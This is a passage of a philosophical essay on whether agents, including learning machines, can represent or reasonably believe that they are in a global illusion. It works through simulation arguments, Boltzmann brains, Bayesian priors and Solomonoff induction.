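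A predicate for global illusions has to cover a whole percept history, and a history doesn't look like any one thing, because some of its percepts correct others. In $M$, the traveller's history begins with a sight of water but ends up counting against water. The hat world suggests a better test, which is what the history as a whole supports. Say that a history *supports* a claim if someone who reasons well from that history would think the claim more likely true than false. Let $h(w)$ be the agent's complete percept history in world $w$, and let $B$ be a set of basic claims about what is around her, such as "there is water here" and "there is sand here". Then define

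$$G(w)\;:\;\; h(w) \text{ supports some claims in } B, \text{ and all of them are false in } w.$$

$G$ is false in $O$, where the history supports water and there is water, and in $M$, where the history supports sand and there is sand. It is true in $S$.

On this definition, nobody can reasonably believe that $G$ is true of herself. If her history supports $p$, then someone who reasons well gives $p$ a probability above one half. $G$ implies that $p$ is false, so the probability of $G$ must be below one half. If the traveller in $S$ found a flaw that made simulation the best explanation of her percepts, her history would no longer support the claim about water, and she would no longer be misled about it. This is why Chantiel's universe of hats is a better example than a plain simulation. The AI there may reasonably conclude that it is in a simulation built by aliens, but its evidence would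 still mislead it about the aliens.

### Worlds or percept histories

In models of this kind, each claim corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. An agent that distinguishes all three worlds has $2^3 = 8$ such sets. One of them is $\{S\}$, the set of worlds where $G$ is true, so this agent can express a global illusion.

Now take an agent whose possibilities are only complete percept histories. Since $O$ and $S$ share a history, it has two possibilities and can form just $2^2 = 4$ sets. In terms of worlds, these are

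$$\varnothing,\quad \{M\},\quad \{O,S\},\quad \{O,M,S\}.$$

The set $\{S\}$ is missing because no claim about percept histories can define it. The truth of such a claim depends only on the history, and $h(O) = h(S)$, so the claim has the same truth value in $O$ as in $S$. But $G$ is false in $O$ and true in $S$, so no claim about percept histories is equivalent to $G$. More time in the desert doesn't help, because the two histories match forever.

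The set $\{O\}$ is missing as well, so this agent can't express the claim that there is water. The closest it can get is $\{O,S\}$, the claim that it has water-like percepts that nothing later corrects. This is roughly what Tom, in Bouwsma's story about the evil genius, insists he means by "flowers". So an agent that can't think its whole life is an illusion also can't think that it isn't.

Even an agent limited to percept histories can suspect that everything so far has been misleading, if it also expects to find out. It only has to imagine a history in which it wakes at forty and its later percepts overturn all the earlier ones. However, it can't express an illusion that never ends.

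An agent can express a little more if its possibilities also cover what it *would* perceive if it acted differently. It can then distinguish a real desert from a lifelong recording, which would continue unchanged whatever the agent did. It still can't distinguish a real desert from a simulation that would respond correctly to every possible action.

Other observers' percepts could help too. In $S$, an engineer standing beside the computer has percepts that nobody has in $O$. An agent that can think about everyone's percept histories can therefore tell $O$ from $S$ in thought, even if it believes in nothing beyond percepts. This won't work for a simulation that nobody could observe from outside, such as one surrounded by hats.

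So the commenter is right that the mirage predicate may not be enough, and Chantiel is right that nobody has to add a special label for base-level reality. The agent can construct $G$ from parts it already has, but only if its hypotheses describe worlds that include more than its percepts. Encountering more mirages doesn't remove that requirement.

### Which worlds are possible for an agent

"Possible for an agent" can also mean something narrower. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), a founding work of epistemic logic, uses possible worlds to analyse knowledge. A world $v$ is *accessible* from a world $w$, written $w\,R\,v$, if $v$ is compatible with everything the agent knows in $w$. The agent knows that $p$ if $p$ is true in every accessible world:

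$$Kp \text{ is true in } w \iff p \text{ is true in every } v \text{ such that } w\,R\,v.$$

An accessible world is one that may be the actual world for all the agent knows. In many models, especially in computer science, two worlds are accessible from each other whenever the agent has received the same information in both. Under that rule, the traveller who drinks can rule out $M$, but $O$ and $S$ remain accessible from each other. So even in $O$, where she has water in her mouth, she doesn't know that there is water.

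Timothy Williamson rejects that result in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He argues that someone who is deceived and someone who isn't are not in symmetrical positions. In $O$ the traveller sees the water, drinks it and knows that it is there. World $S$ contains no water, so it is incompatible with what she knows and therefore isn't accessible from $O$. In $S$ she can't know that there is water, because there isn't any, and nothing she does know rules out $O$. So $S\,R\,O$ holds and $O\,R\,S$ doesn't.

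This is less odd than it sounds. A man under general anaesthetic can't tell that he is unconscious, but it doesn't follow that you can't tell that you are conscious. The deceived traveller doesn't know that there is water, and she can't tell that she doesn't know, because for all she knows she is in $O$, where she would know.

A skeptic will answer that the traveller has the same evidence in both worlds. If her evidence in $S$ differed from her evidence in $O$, she could notice the difference and work out that she was being deceived. Williamson replies that this assumes we can always tell what our evidence is. He holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows, and he doubts that anyone can always tell what she knows. His best-known example is a man who feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that he never notices a change. At some moment he still feels cold but isn't in a position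 to know that he does. If we can fail to know even that we feel cold, we can also miss a difference in our evidence.

The reply defeats the skeptic's argument that the evidence must be the same, but it does little to help the traveller if she starts to wonder which world she is in. She can only point to the water, and she would do that just as confidently in $S$.

Accessibility is also a poor guide to what an agent can represent. If Williamson is right, $S$ isn't accessible to the traveller who has drunk from a real oasis, but she can easily imagine that a computer produced the taste. The dog whose sensations all come from a computer presumably can't conceive of its actual world, yet that world is accessible to it because nothing the dog knows rules it out.

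In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to model such gaps. For each world, they add a set of sentences the agent is *aware* of. The agent explicitly believes a sentence only if it is in that set and true in every world the agent considers possible. The traveller's set includes a sentence that means $G$, whether or not any world where $G$ is true is accessible to her, while the dog's set has no such sentence.

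### Some errors and nothing but errors

Most people readily admit that some of their beliefs are false, but this is only a small step towards suspecting all of them, as David Makinson's paradox of the preface (1965) shows. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one, but she writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. Her beliefs can't all be true, though each seems reasonable.

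Suppose the book contains 300 statements, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all are true is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent, so she is right to expect at least one mistake. The chance that all are false is $0.01^{300}$, or $10^{-600}$.

If the statements are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the author claims in the preface that at least one of them is wrong, or $\neg s_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg s_n$. If every statement were wrong, $\neg s_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg s_n$ would hold. She can take the preface seriously by imagining, for each statement, a world where it is wrong because she misread a date or miscopied a figure. None of these has to be a world where every statement is wrong. To imagine that, she would do better to think of a single cause, such as a forger who wrote every document in the archive she used. Her mistakes would then no longer be independent,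 so the figure of $10^{-600}$ would no longer apply.

Descartes's demon is a cause of this kind. An agent with only the correction reading of "illusion" can admit, as the author does, that it may be mistaken, but it can't describe a demon that is never discovered.

The word "all" also needs care. Suppose the traveller comes to believe "all my beliefs are false". This is one of her beliefs, so if it were true, it would also be false. It must therefore be false, which means at least one of her beliefs is true. "All my perceptions mislead me" avoids this problem because it isn't a perception.

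The set $B$ in the definition of $G$ leaves out claims that no deceiver could make false, such as "either there is water here or there isn't", even though a percept history supports them too. Which other claims $B$ leaves out is partly a matter of choice, and that choice can decide whether a case counts as a global illusion. In Schwitzgebel's simulated city, a resident is right about her chair and wrong about other continents. $G$ is false of her if $B$ includes claims about chairs, but may be true of her if $B$ covers only distant places. Two people who agree about everything in her world may therefore disagree about whether she is in a global illusion, because they chose different sets $B$.

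### A separate dimension for sensory input

In the three-desert model, each world already settles what the traveller perceives. In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) proposes a model in which an agent's possibilities have an extra dimension for sensory input. He uses it to answer the question of what, if anything, we learn for certain from perception. Schwarz can see through his window that it is raining, but he shouldn't become certain of it, because the "rain" could be part of a film set, or someone could have replaced the windows with LCD screens.

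The question matters because the standard rule for changing probabilities needs an answer. On learning $E$, an agent should give each claim $A$ the probability it previously had given $E$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = P_{\text{old}}(A \mid E).$$

This makes $E$ itself certain, so $E$ can hardly be "it is raining". Richard Jeffrey tried to do without certainty. On his account, a glimpse of a tablecloth in bad light might raise your probability that the cloth is green to 0.6. Schwarz objects that Jeffrey never explains how the glimpse and your earlier beliefs together produce that number. If you look again from the same place, you have the same kind of experience, but it should barely change your beliefs.

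To find a solution, Schwarz imagines designing a robot that looks for mushrooms. Its camera signals are ambiguous, because a small cube nearby can produce the same signal as a larger one further away. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of a corresponding tag, which could be as uninformative as the letter "A". The robot's possibilities are pairs $\langle w, i\rangle$ of a world and a tag. Schwarz calls any set of these pairs a *complex* proposition, by analogy with complex numbers. The proposition is *real* if it depends only on the world and *imaginary* if it depends only on the tag.

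Suppose the robot gives red, green and blue a probability of $\tfrac13$ each for the tablecloth. It expects a certain tag with probability $\tfrac14$ if the cloth is green and $\tfrac18$ if it is red or blue. When the tag arrives, the probability of green rises to $\tfrac12$ and the other two fall to $\tfrac14$ each. The robot now expects the same tag if it looks again from the same spot, so a second look barely changes these probabilities.

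These pairs can also express illusions. Let $i_1$ be the tag the robot gets when something looks like water. A local illusion of water is then the complex proposition

$$\{\langle w, i_1\rangle : \text{there is no water in } w\}.$$

A global illusion involves the whole sequence $\bar{\imath}$ of tags that the robot ever receives, rather than a single tag. The proposition contains every pair $\langle w, \bar{\imath}\rangle$ in which $\bar{\imath}$ supports at least one claim in $B$ and every claim in $B$ that it supports is false in $w$. The robot's own probabilities can determine which claims a sequence supports. Its space of possibilities can therefore represent a global illusion without anyone having to label a world "base-level".

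It is less clear whether the robot could *think* that it is deceived, because Schwarz sees no need to call imaginary and complex propositions true or false. He takes their probabilities to describe how the robot would change its beliefs about the world if a signal arrived. If the robot gives some probability to "no water, together with $i_1$", it is disposed to keep some doubt that there is water when $i_1$ arrives. This makes the robot cautious about its camera, but it may have no belief about the camera, much as the chess program has no belief about possibility.

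To have the thought, the robot needs a real proposition, so its worlds have to include the robot itself, with a camera and signals that something causes. "A computer sends my camera all its signals, and there is no water" is then a true or false claim about the world. The tags don't provide this knowledge. Schwarz remarks that even if the robot learned electrochemistry, its tags need not be logically related in any interesting way to what it had learned. It would still have to find out that it is the machine with that camera.

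Schwarz also suggests how "it appears that $p$" might get a definite meaning. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have measured them. He suggests that part of the visual system may make a single guess about the scene without using everything the person knows. An agent built this way could compare such guesses with its considered beliefs and class the mismatches as illusions. It would then have a local predicate that doesn't require later percepts to correct the appearance, though its considered beliefs would still depend on its percepts.

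The traveller receives the same tags in $O$ and in $S$, so becoming certain of them rules out neither world. If she gave $S$ some probability at the start, she can never reduce it to zero this way. Williamson would say that in $O$ she has more evidence than her tags, because she also knows that there is water.

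## What probability a global illusion can have

The traveller at the oasis can form the thought that a computer has supplied every percept of her life. To decide how seriously to take it, she can start with some probability for it, her *prior*, and revise that as she perceives more. Bayes's rule tells her how. Let $O$ now stand for the hypothesis that her world is an ordinary one and $S$ for the hypothesis that it is a perfect simulation of such a world, and let $E$ be everything she has perceived. Then

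$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(O\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(O)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid O)}.$$

Her new odds are her old odds multiplied by the *Bayes factor*, which compares how strongly each hypothesis led her to expect what she perceived.

Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they give the same probability to every possible percept history. $S$ and $O$ are equivalent by definition, so the Bayes factor is 1 whatever she perceives, and their odds never change. If these are the only two hypotheses and she gives $S$ a probability of 0.01 as a child, she should still give it 0.01 in old age.

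An imperfect simulation is different. Suppose that on each day it has a probability of 0.001 of showing her a visible fault, such as a camel walking through a wall, and that this never happens in an ordinary world. A day without a fault then has a probability of 0.999 in the simulation and 1 in the ordinary world. If she starts at 0.01 again, then after 1,000 faultless days the probability of the simulation is

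$$\frac{0.01\times 0.999^{1000}}{0.01\times 0.999^{1000}+0.99}\approx\frac{0.00368}{0.99368}\approx 0.0037.$$

After 10,000 such days, or about 27 years, the probability of the faulty simulation is roughly one in two million. But these days are not evidence against the perfect simulation. If she starts with 0.01 for each kind of simulation and 0.98 for the ordinary world, then after 1,000 days the probability of the perfect one has risen slightly, to 0.01006, because it gains a share of the probability the faulty one has lost. The odds of the perfect simulation against the ordinary world are still 1 to 98.

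So it matters which simulation hypothesis someone has in mind. In *Universe creation on a computer*, McCabe (2018) discusses the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that our universe is a program that runs on a digital computer in another universe and represents every property of everything in ours. McCabe argues that space would then have to be finite and made of discrete parts, so physicists could in principle refute the suggestion. A simulation hypothesis is much harder to test if the simulators fill in microscopic detail only when somebody is about to look.

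McCabe also points out that victims of some illusions can check whether they are in one. If a kidnapped brain's illusion copies the real world in detail, the science the victim learns there is accurate, and the victim may discover that no computer could stimulate a brain so convincingly. Someone who has lived since birth in an illusion unlike the real world can't check this way.

### Confidence that one is misled

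Suppose the traveller's evidence makes it 95 per cent likely that there is water ahead, and call this claim $H$. If there is no water, her evidence has misled her about $H$, because it supported something false. So

$$P(E \text{ misleads her about } H\mid E)=P(\neg H\mid E)=0.05.$$

The agent represents the possibility that she is misled and gives it a definite probability. But she can't be confident both of $H$ and of being misled about $H$, since the two probabilities add up to 1.

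This assumes that she knows what her evidence is and what it supports. Sophie Horowitz's "Epistemic Akrasia" (2014) is about people who don't. A detective, Sam, works through the night and correctly concludes that his evidence points to Lucy as the jewel thief. His partner then reminds him that his late-night reasoning is nearly always sloppy. Some philosophers, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, have argued that in such cases Sam may keep believing that Lucy did it, because his evidence does show that, while also believing that his evidence probably doesn't show it. This combination is called *epistemic akrasia*, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. Horowitz thinks it is usually irrational, because Sam would have to conclude that he had reached the truth by luck, from evidence that pointed elsewhere, and he has no reason to think he was lucky.

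She allows an exception, in which a dart can land only on the points of a grid and you can tell where it landed to within one step up, down, left or right. Your evidence therefore leaves open five points, the true one and its four neighbours, though you can't tell which five they are. Let *Ring* be the claim that the dart is on one of those four neighbours. You should give Ring a probability of 4/5. But if the dart is on one of them, Ring is true and your evidence supports it only to degree 1/5, because the five points left open are then centred on that neighbour and include none of the other three. If the dart is in the middle, your evidence supports Ring, but Ring is false. Your evidence about Ring is therefore misleading wherever the dart is, and you can work this out.

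In *Epistemic Akrasia: No Apology Required* (2022), Christensen goes further than Horowitz and argues that akrasia itself never makes beliefs irrational, though akratic beliefs can be irrational for other reasons.

The dart example shows that an agent unsure what its evidence is can be certain that the evidence misleads it about some claim. This is little help to a skeptic, because Ring is a peculiar claim, defined in terms of the spot where the dart landed, and "there is water here" isn't defined that way. A traveller who knows what she has perceived and what it supports still can't be confident that it misleads her about the water.

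### Where the priors come from

Since percepts can't change the odds between $S$ and $O$, those odds depend entirely on the priors. Some philosophers think the ordinary world deserves a higher prior because it explains our experience better. Jonathan Vogel argued for this in "Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation" (1990). We never find two solid objects in the same place at the same time. If there are solid objects in places, this needs no further explanation, because it is part of what it is to be a solid object in a place. If a computer produces our experience instead, two of its records could contain the same coordinates, so the program needs an extra rule to prevent it. A skeptical hypothesis needs many such rules to explain the same experience that the ordinary world explains without them.

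Michael Huemer's "Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories" (2016) raises a different objection: the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis predicts almost nothing. Scientists could give a brain in a vat flashes of light, a sensation of endless falling, or pure noise. As an invented example, suppose they could produce a thousand equally likely kinds of experience, only one of which resembles life among stable objects, and that an ordinary world would almost certainly produce that kind. Someone who initially gave the vat hypothesis a probability of 0.01 should then lower it to about 0.00001 after having that kind of experience.

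The skeptic can reply that her scientists *intend* to imitate an ordinary world. That makes the hypotheses observationally equivalent, so the Bayes factor no longer counts against her. But scientists with this intention were only one of the thousand equally likely possibilities, so her prior falls from 0.01 to 0.00001, which hurts her hypothesis as much as the Bayes factor did. Her better reply is to dispute that the possibilities are equally likely. People who feed a brain experiences may well prefer coherent ones, just as most video games have floors and walls.

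The skeptic can also ask why simple explanations should be more likely to be true. We can't answer that they have worked well so far, because a perfect simulation of a world where they work well would contain the same record of success. So the preference for the ordinary world has to be in place before any percepts arrive, and she will say that we put it there because we like the result.

I think the skeptic is right that nobody has proved the preference correct. But giving every hypothesis an equal prior isn't neutral either, because the result depends on how we count hypotheses. The odds are even if we count the vat and the ordinary world as one hypothesis each, but they become a thousand to one in favour of the vat if we divide the vat hypothesis into a thousand versions. So the skeptic needs some preference among priors as much as her opponent does.

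### Bostrom's simulation argument

Nick Bostrom's "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003) tries to get a probability by counting people. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive long enough to be able to run detailed simulations of their ancestors. Let $f_I$ be the fraction of those that are interested in doing so, and let $N_I$ be the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. Assume that a simulation contains about as many people as a civilisation's real history up to that stage. Then the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

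$$f_{\text{sim}}=\frac{f_P\,f_I\,N_I}{f_P\,f_I\,N_I+1}.$$

If only one civilisation in a hundred survives, and only one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, but each of these runs a million, then $f_P f_I N_I = 100$ and $f_{\text{sim}}$ is about 0.99. Because $N_I$ could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive, almost no surviving civilisations are interested, or almost everyone with our kind of experience is simulated. He adds a principle of indifference. If you know that a fraction $x$ of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing you know distinguishes you from the rest, you should assign a probability of $x$ to being simulated.

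Chalmers, who accepts a version of this argument, puts the probability that we live in a simulation at 25 per cent or more. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, thinks this is far too high. The argument was supposed to show that our own picture of the world makes vast numbers of simulated people likely, so he thinks it loses much of its force whenever its defenders have to say of the simulators, "who knows why they would bother?" Research wouldn't obviously require simulating whole lives, and doing so for entertainment would be rather sadistic. He also doubts that software could be conscious. A slight change in when a neuron fires may change which pattern of activity it takes part in, and slow electrical rhythms influence this timing. Those rhythms depend on physical details of brains that computers don't share.

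Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so no humanlike mind can rely on exact timing. He suggests that even a doubter should accept a 10 per cent chance that conscious simulated people are possible and a 10 per cent chance that somebody makes many of them. If these are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated, which is enough to take seriously. Godfrey-Smith grants the first 10 per cent but thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would simulate billions of people in enough detail to include all their hot showers and skateboard crashes. Their estimates differ because they disagree about consciousness and about what simulators would want, and the formula can't settle either question.

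A more basic objection is that Bostrom's argument relies on evidence that its conclusion puts in doubt. We learned what computers can do by perceiving our world, and if that world is a simulation, the physics we learned may not hold where the simulators live. Birch (2013), in *On the 'simulation argument' and selective scepticism*, objects that Bostrom has to be selectively skeptical, because Bostrom assumes that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computation but not about what we are made of. If I can trust what I have read about the physics of computers, why can't I trust my impression that I have physical hands? Birch argues that two ways of removing the assumption don't preserve Bostrom's conclusion. He also argues that such selective skepticism might be reasonable in unusual circumstances, but that we aren't in them.

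Bostrom has a partial defence, since his simulators recreate their own past. What people in such a simulation learn about computers is also true outside it, so they could trust that evidence even while doubting their evidence about their own hands. But simulators could also invent worlds with quite different physics, and someone who gave much weight to being in one of those could no longer use her physics to estimate how many simulations there are. The argument therefore works only for people who take seriously the possibility of a faithful simulation while ignoring the possibility of an invented world.

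### Boltzmann brains

*Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013) objects to Bostrom's simulation argument by using similar reasoning to reach the incompatible conclusion that I am a conscious being who formed by chance in a random fluctuation.

Physicists call such a being a *Boltzmann brain*, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that our part of the universe might be a rare fluctuation in a cosmos that is otherwise in equilibrium, with no order left. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that small fluctuations are far more common than large ones. If chance produced our surroundings, it would much more often have produced a single brain with false memories of a life on Earth. Such a brain fits the definition of a global illusion a little awkwardly, because its percept history may last only a moment and it is misled mostly by memories of percepts it never had.

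The numbers come from Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*. A brain's worth of matter appears by chance at a rate of roughly $e^{-10^{66}}$, a number so small that it makes no difference whether we count per second or per century. In a universe the size of the one we can observe and as old as ours is now, the expected number of such brains is practically zero. But some cosmological models describe a universe that lasts for about $e^{10^{122}}$ seconds. The expected number is then

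$$e^{-10^{66}}\times e^{10^{122}}\approx e^{10^{122}},$$

while there would be at most about $10^{124}$ ordinary observers.

Carroll argues that looking at our bodies or the sky can't show that we aren't Boltzmann brains. In a universe where most observers are chance fluctuations, some of those fluctuations have arms, legs and telescopes. Astronomers can also detect radiation left over from the Big Bang. If it were a chance fluctuation, it should be gone when they look again a second later, and it never is. But Carroll answers that chance also produces observers who seem to remember having just looked twice, and that they vastly outnumber the ordinary observers with the same memories.

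Carroll objects that believing oneself to be a Boltzmann brain is *cognitively unstable*. Suppose cosmology convinces me that I am almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. Then my memories of cosmology are almost certainly random, and I no longer have any reason to believe what convinced me. Carroll admits that the hypothesis may be true and that no evidence could count against it. He recommends giving a prior of zero, or very nearly zero, to any cosmological model in which Boltzmann brains dominate. He thinks it wouldn't be enough to accept such a model and assume that we are among its few ordinary observers. That "seems like cheating", because it favours the answer we want on the basis of a fact that nobody in our position could check.

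Cosmologists still use Boltzmann brains to test their models. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) requires ordinary observers to outnumber them and derives an upper limit on how long each cycle of the universe can last. Others doubt the estimates of how common these brains are. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) argues that counting the possible states that contain brains isn't enough, because gravity makes matter clump into stars and planets, where brains should be much more common than in a fluctuation in the smooth early universe.

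### Whether the instability is real

In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) finds it disturbing to need a special principle of cognitive instability when ordinary Bayesian reasoning should be enough. In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) argues that there is no instability.

In Elga's example, you swallow a pill from a bottle that you are fairly sure contains aspirin. Then you look at the label, which seems to read "Labelscramble", followed by a warning that this drug makes people hallucinate random labels. If you trust your eyes, you should conclude that you have taken a drug that makes them untrustworthy. But then your only reason to think you have taken it seems to be something you read with untrustworthy eyes.

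Bayes's rule removes the puzzle, because the conclusions it gives in the following cases don't undermine themselves. If you were certain beforehand that only Labelscramble could make you see those words, then seeing them proves that you have taken it, because you wouldn't have seen them otherwise, whether or not your eyes are reliable. If many mishaps, such as a misprinted label or another drug, were all equally likely to produce the same sight, you should be confident that *something* is wrong but not confident of any particular explanation. If Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, while misprinted bottles always carry the name of a real drug, then a readable label is almost decisive evidence that you haven't taken Labelscramble.

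A Boltzmann brain could have any jumble of sensations, so coherent experience like yours is extremely improbable if you are one. Elga considers a reader who accepts indifference and so thinks she is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain if the universe is large. She should probably conclude that the universe is small, despite cosmological evidence that seems to show the opposite. If that evidence were so strong that she could not believe the universe is small, other suspicious hypotheses would also become more probable, such as that she is insane or that every scientist she has met is an actor. Her evidence would have raised the probability that she is deceived, but no particular explanation would be likely, so she should believe that something is badly wrong without knowing what.

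Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, argue that you can accept the large universe as well. They start with a high prior for being an ordinary observer. If the odds of being a Boltzmann brain started at 1 to 100, your evidence would have to be 100 times more probable for such a brain than for an ordinary observer to make the odds even. It is less probable, because most of what a random brain could experience is chaos, so the odds get longer. A skeptic may specify a Boltzmann brain with *coherent* experiences. Coherent experience supports that narrower hypothesis, but it still lowers the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain of any kind.

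This shows that cosmology gives you no new reason to think you are deceived, but it doesn't justify the high prior, because Dogramaci and Schoenfield assume that traditional skepticism already has an answer. They also have to reject the indifference principle, because they let you be confident that you are not a Boltzmann brain while believing that most observers with exactly your experiences are. Carroll would call that cheating. By contrast, Avni (2023) holds in *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle* that it may be rational to believe that your brain is probably a Boltzmann brain.

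Elga's diagnosis also leaves a difficulty about memory. In the pill case, you learned about drugs and labels before you swallowed anything, and nobody doubts what you learned. But if you suspect you are a Boltzmann brain, you can't safely rely on any earlier period. Elga puts everything you need into the prior, so you can work out how probable your evidence would be without consulting your memories of physics. But working it out takes time. As Godfrey-Smith observes, someone who doubts everything before the last half second can't be sure that she remembered to carry the 2. Elga shows that the belief could be well supported, but a person who holds it may be unable to check the supporting calculation.

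### Whether simulations have the same fault

In *Reality+*, Chalmers uses Carroll's instability argument to dismiss Boltzmann brains but takes the simulation hypothesis seriously. Godfrey-Smith asks whether he can consistently do both. In the film *Dark City* (1998), strangers rearrange people's memories every night. If hidden agents control our world, they could have done the same to us, so someone who suspects them should also doubt her memories of the science that led her to suspect them. If this instability rules out Boltzmann brains, it should rule out simulations too.

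Godfrey-Smith rejects Carroll's argument in both cases, so he doesn't claim that the simulation hypothesis undermines itself. Carroll's reasoning is supposed to make the Boltzmann brain hypothesis as improbable as it was before we studied cosmology. Godfrey-Smith thinks we can't go back. If physics gave us a reason to expect huge numbers of such brains, we expect many of them to be going through Carroll's reasoning now and wrongly feeling reassured.

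Chalmers denies that the simulation and Boltzmann brain hypotheses are alike. According to his simulation realism, memories in an ordinary simulation are mostly true and science correctly describes the world that people live in, so a person can come to think she is simulated without giving up the evidence that persuaded her. Someone who concludes that she is a Boltzmann brain has to give up all the evidence that led her there. Chalmers also concedes that pointing out this instability is only a first step towards answering the skeptic about Boltzmann brains. Godfrey-Smith accepts that someone in a simulation *can* go on trusting her memory, but he asks what reason she has to do so when, by her own account, agents with unknown motives control it.

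Chalmers has the stronger argument about the perfect simulation, because that hypothesis already specifies that the memories are accurate. His argument is less clearly the stronger one for the broader hypothesis that we are in *some* simulation, to which he gives a probability of 25 per cent. That hypothesis includes simulators who edit memories, and the larger their share of the probability, the more the hypothesis undermines itself. Someone who thought most simulators edit memories, as the strangers in *Dark City* do, would face a milder form of the Boltzmann brain's problem.

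These arguments are all about belief. Carroll has to understand the hypothesis that he is a Boltzmann brain to work out what it would imply about his memories, and he accepts that it may be true. Similarly, we understand the sentence "it is raining, but I have no reason to think so". It is often true of people in windowless rooms, although nobody could sensibly believe it of herself. Instability could at most show that nobody can reasonably hold a certain belief on certain grounds, not that nobody can have the thought.

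A Boltzmann brain may well be unable to believe that it is one. It has had no contact with brains or galaxies, so if Putnam's causal constraint is correct, its word "brain" doesn't refer to brains. This limit would come from the theory of content and would apply even if the belief were stable.

A recent proposal rejects the hypothesis as a mistaken question instead of assigning it a low probability. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate Müller's view that each of us is, at any moment, an abstract pattern of data that isn't located in any world. The same pattern occurs in ordinary people and in Boltzmann brains. Müller thinks it is a mistake to ask which of them you are, just as it is a mistake to ask whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or your right. On his view, you can only ask what you will experience next, and his theory makes orderly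 continuations far more probable than sudden disintegration, however many Boltzmann brains there are. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) agrees that the problem is about priors, not cosmology. It argues that without some preference among hypotheses, we would have to conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains even if the universe contained none.

McQueen, who believes in an external world, objects that it isn't clear what Müller's probabilities are probabilities *of*. If there are selves in addition to the patterns, we could count them, but Müller's solution was meant to avoid such counting. If there are only patterns, nothing makes one of them the next moment of your life. The patterns for reading the next sentence, rereading this one and throwing the page away all exist equally.

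Even if Müller can answer this, his theory has a drawback. Someone who accepts it can worry that her next percepts will be chaos, but she can't express the worry that she is a Boltzmann brain now. She is like the agent in the desert, who couldn't distinguish a lifelong simulation from a real oasis even in thought, because the only possibilities that agent could represent were complete percept histories.

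## What a machine that learns only from its inputs can represent

Computer scientists have described in detail what an ideal learner could conclude from its percepts alone. The best-known method is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It predicts the next item in a sequence from every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, giving short programs more weight than long ones. Each program is in effect a hypothesis about where the percepts come from. If such a learner can represent a global illusion, it must do so with these programs.

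### Two programs with the same output

Suppose the percepts arrive as a string $x$ of zeros and ones. Choose a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program, and write the programs in zeros and ones too. A program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ gets the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin once for every bit. The learner's probability for $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

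$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

When a new bit arrives, the learner discards every program that got it wrong. To predict the next bit, it compares the weight of the surviving programs that output 0 next to the weight of those that output 1. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) gives an example of why this favours regular patterns. A program that prints $n$ zeros only has to specify $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. A program that prints the results of $n$ coin tosses usually has to list them all. So a million zeros need about 20 bits plus some fixed overhead, while a million coin tosses need about a million bits. No computer can calculate $M$ exactly, and researchers use it as an ideal to compare real learners against.

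Now suppose the learner is a robot whose camera shows a desert. Program $D$ computes the physics of a desert and outputs what a camera there would record. Program $C$ computes a different world, which contains a computer that simulates the same desert, and outputs what the simulated camera would record. The two outputs match bit for bit. If $C$ is 20 bits longer than $D$, its weight is smaller by a factor of

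$$2^{-20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

The two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, so $C$ will have about a millionth of $D$'s weight for ever.

The 20 bits are only an illustration. $C$ will often be longer because it has to describe an outer world and locate a computer in it. But $C$ could be the shorter program if the desert's laws are complicated and a computer that uses them would arise in an outer world with very simple laws.

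The comparison also depends on the choice of $U$. Suppose a universal computer $V$ can run a program $p$ in two ways. If the digit 1 comes before $p$, $V$ first simulates an outer world with a computer in it and has that computer run $p$. If 21 zeros come before $p$, $V$ runs it directly. On $V$, the simulated desert is 20 bits shorter than the direct one and so has about a million times its weight. The choice of universal computer usually matters little. As *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes, changing it changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount, and a long enough percept history normally outweighs a fixed amount. Here the history can't, because both programs produce the same percepts, so the odds between the desert and its simulation depend entirely on which universal computer was chosen before the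 robot saw anything.

It is less clear that the robot represents two possibilities. It does if its hypotheses are programs, but if they are probability distributions over percept histories, it represents only one, because $C$ and $D$ give the same distribution. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines the learner's probabilities in both ways and notes that the results agree up to a constant factor. Müller remarks that induction can identify a simulated world only "up to predictive equivalence", since its goal is to predict the future, not to explain it.

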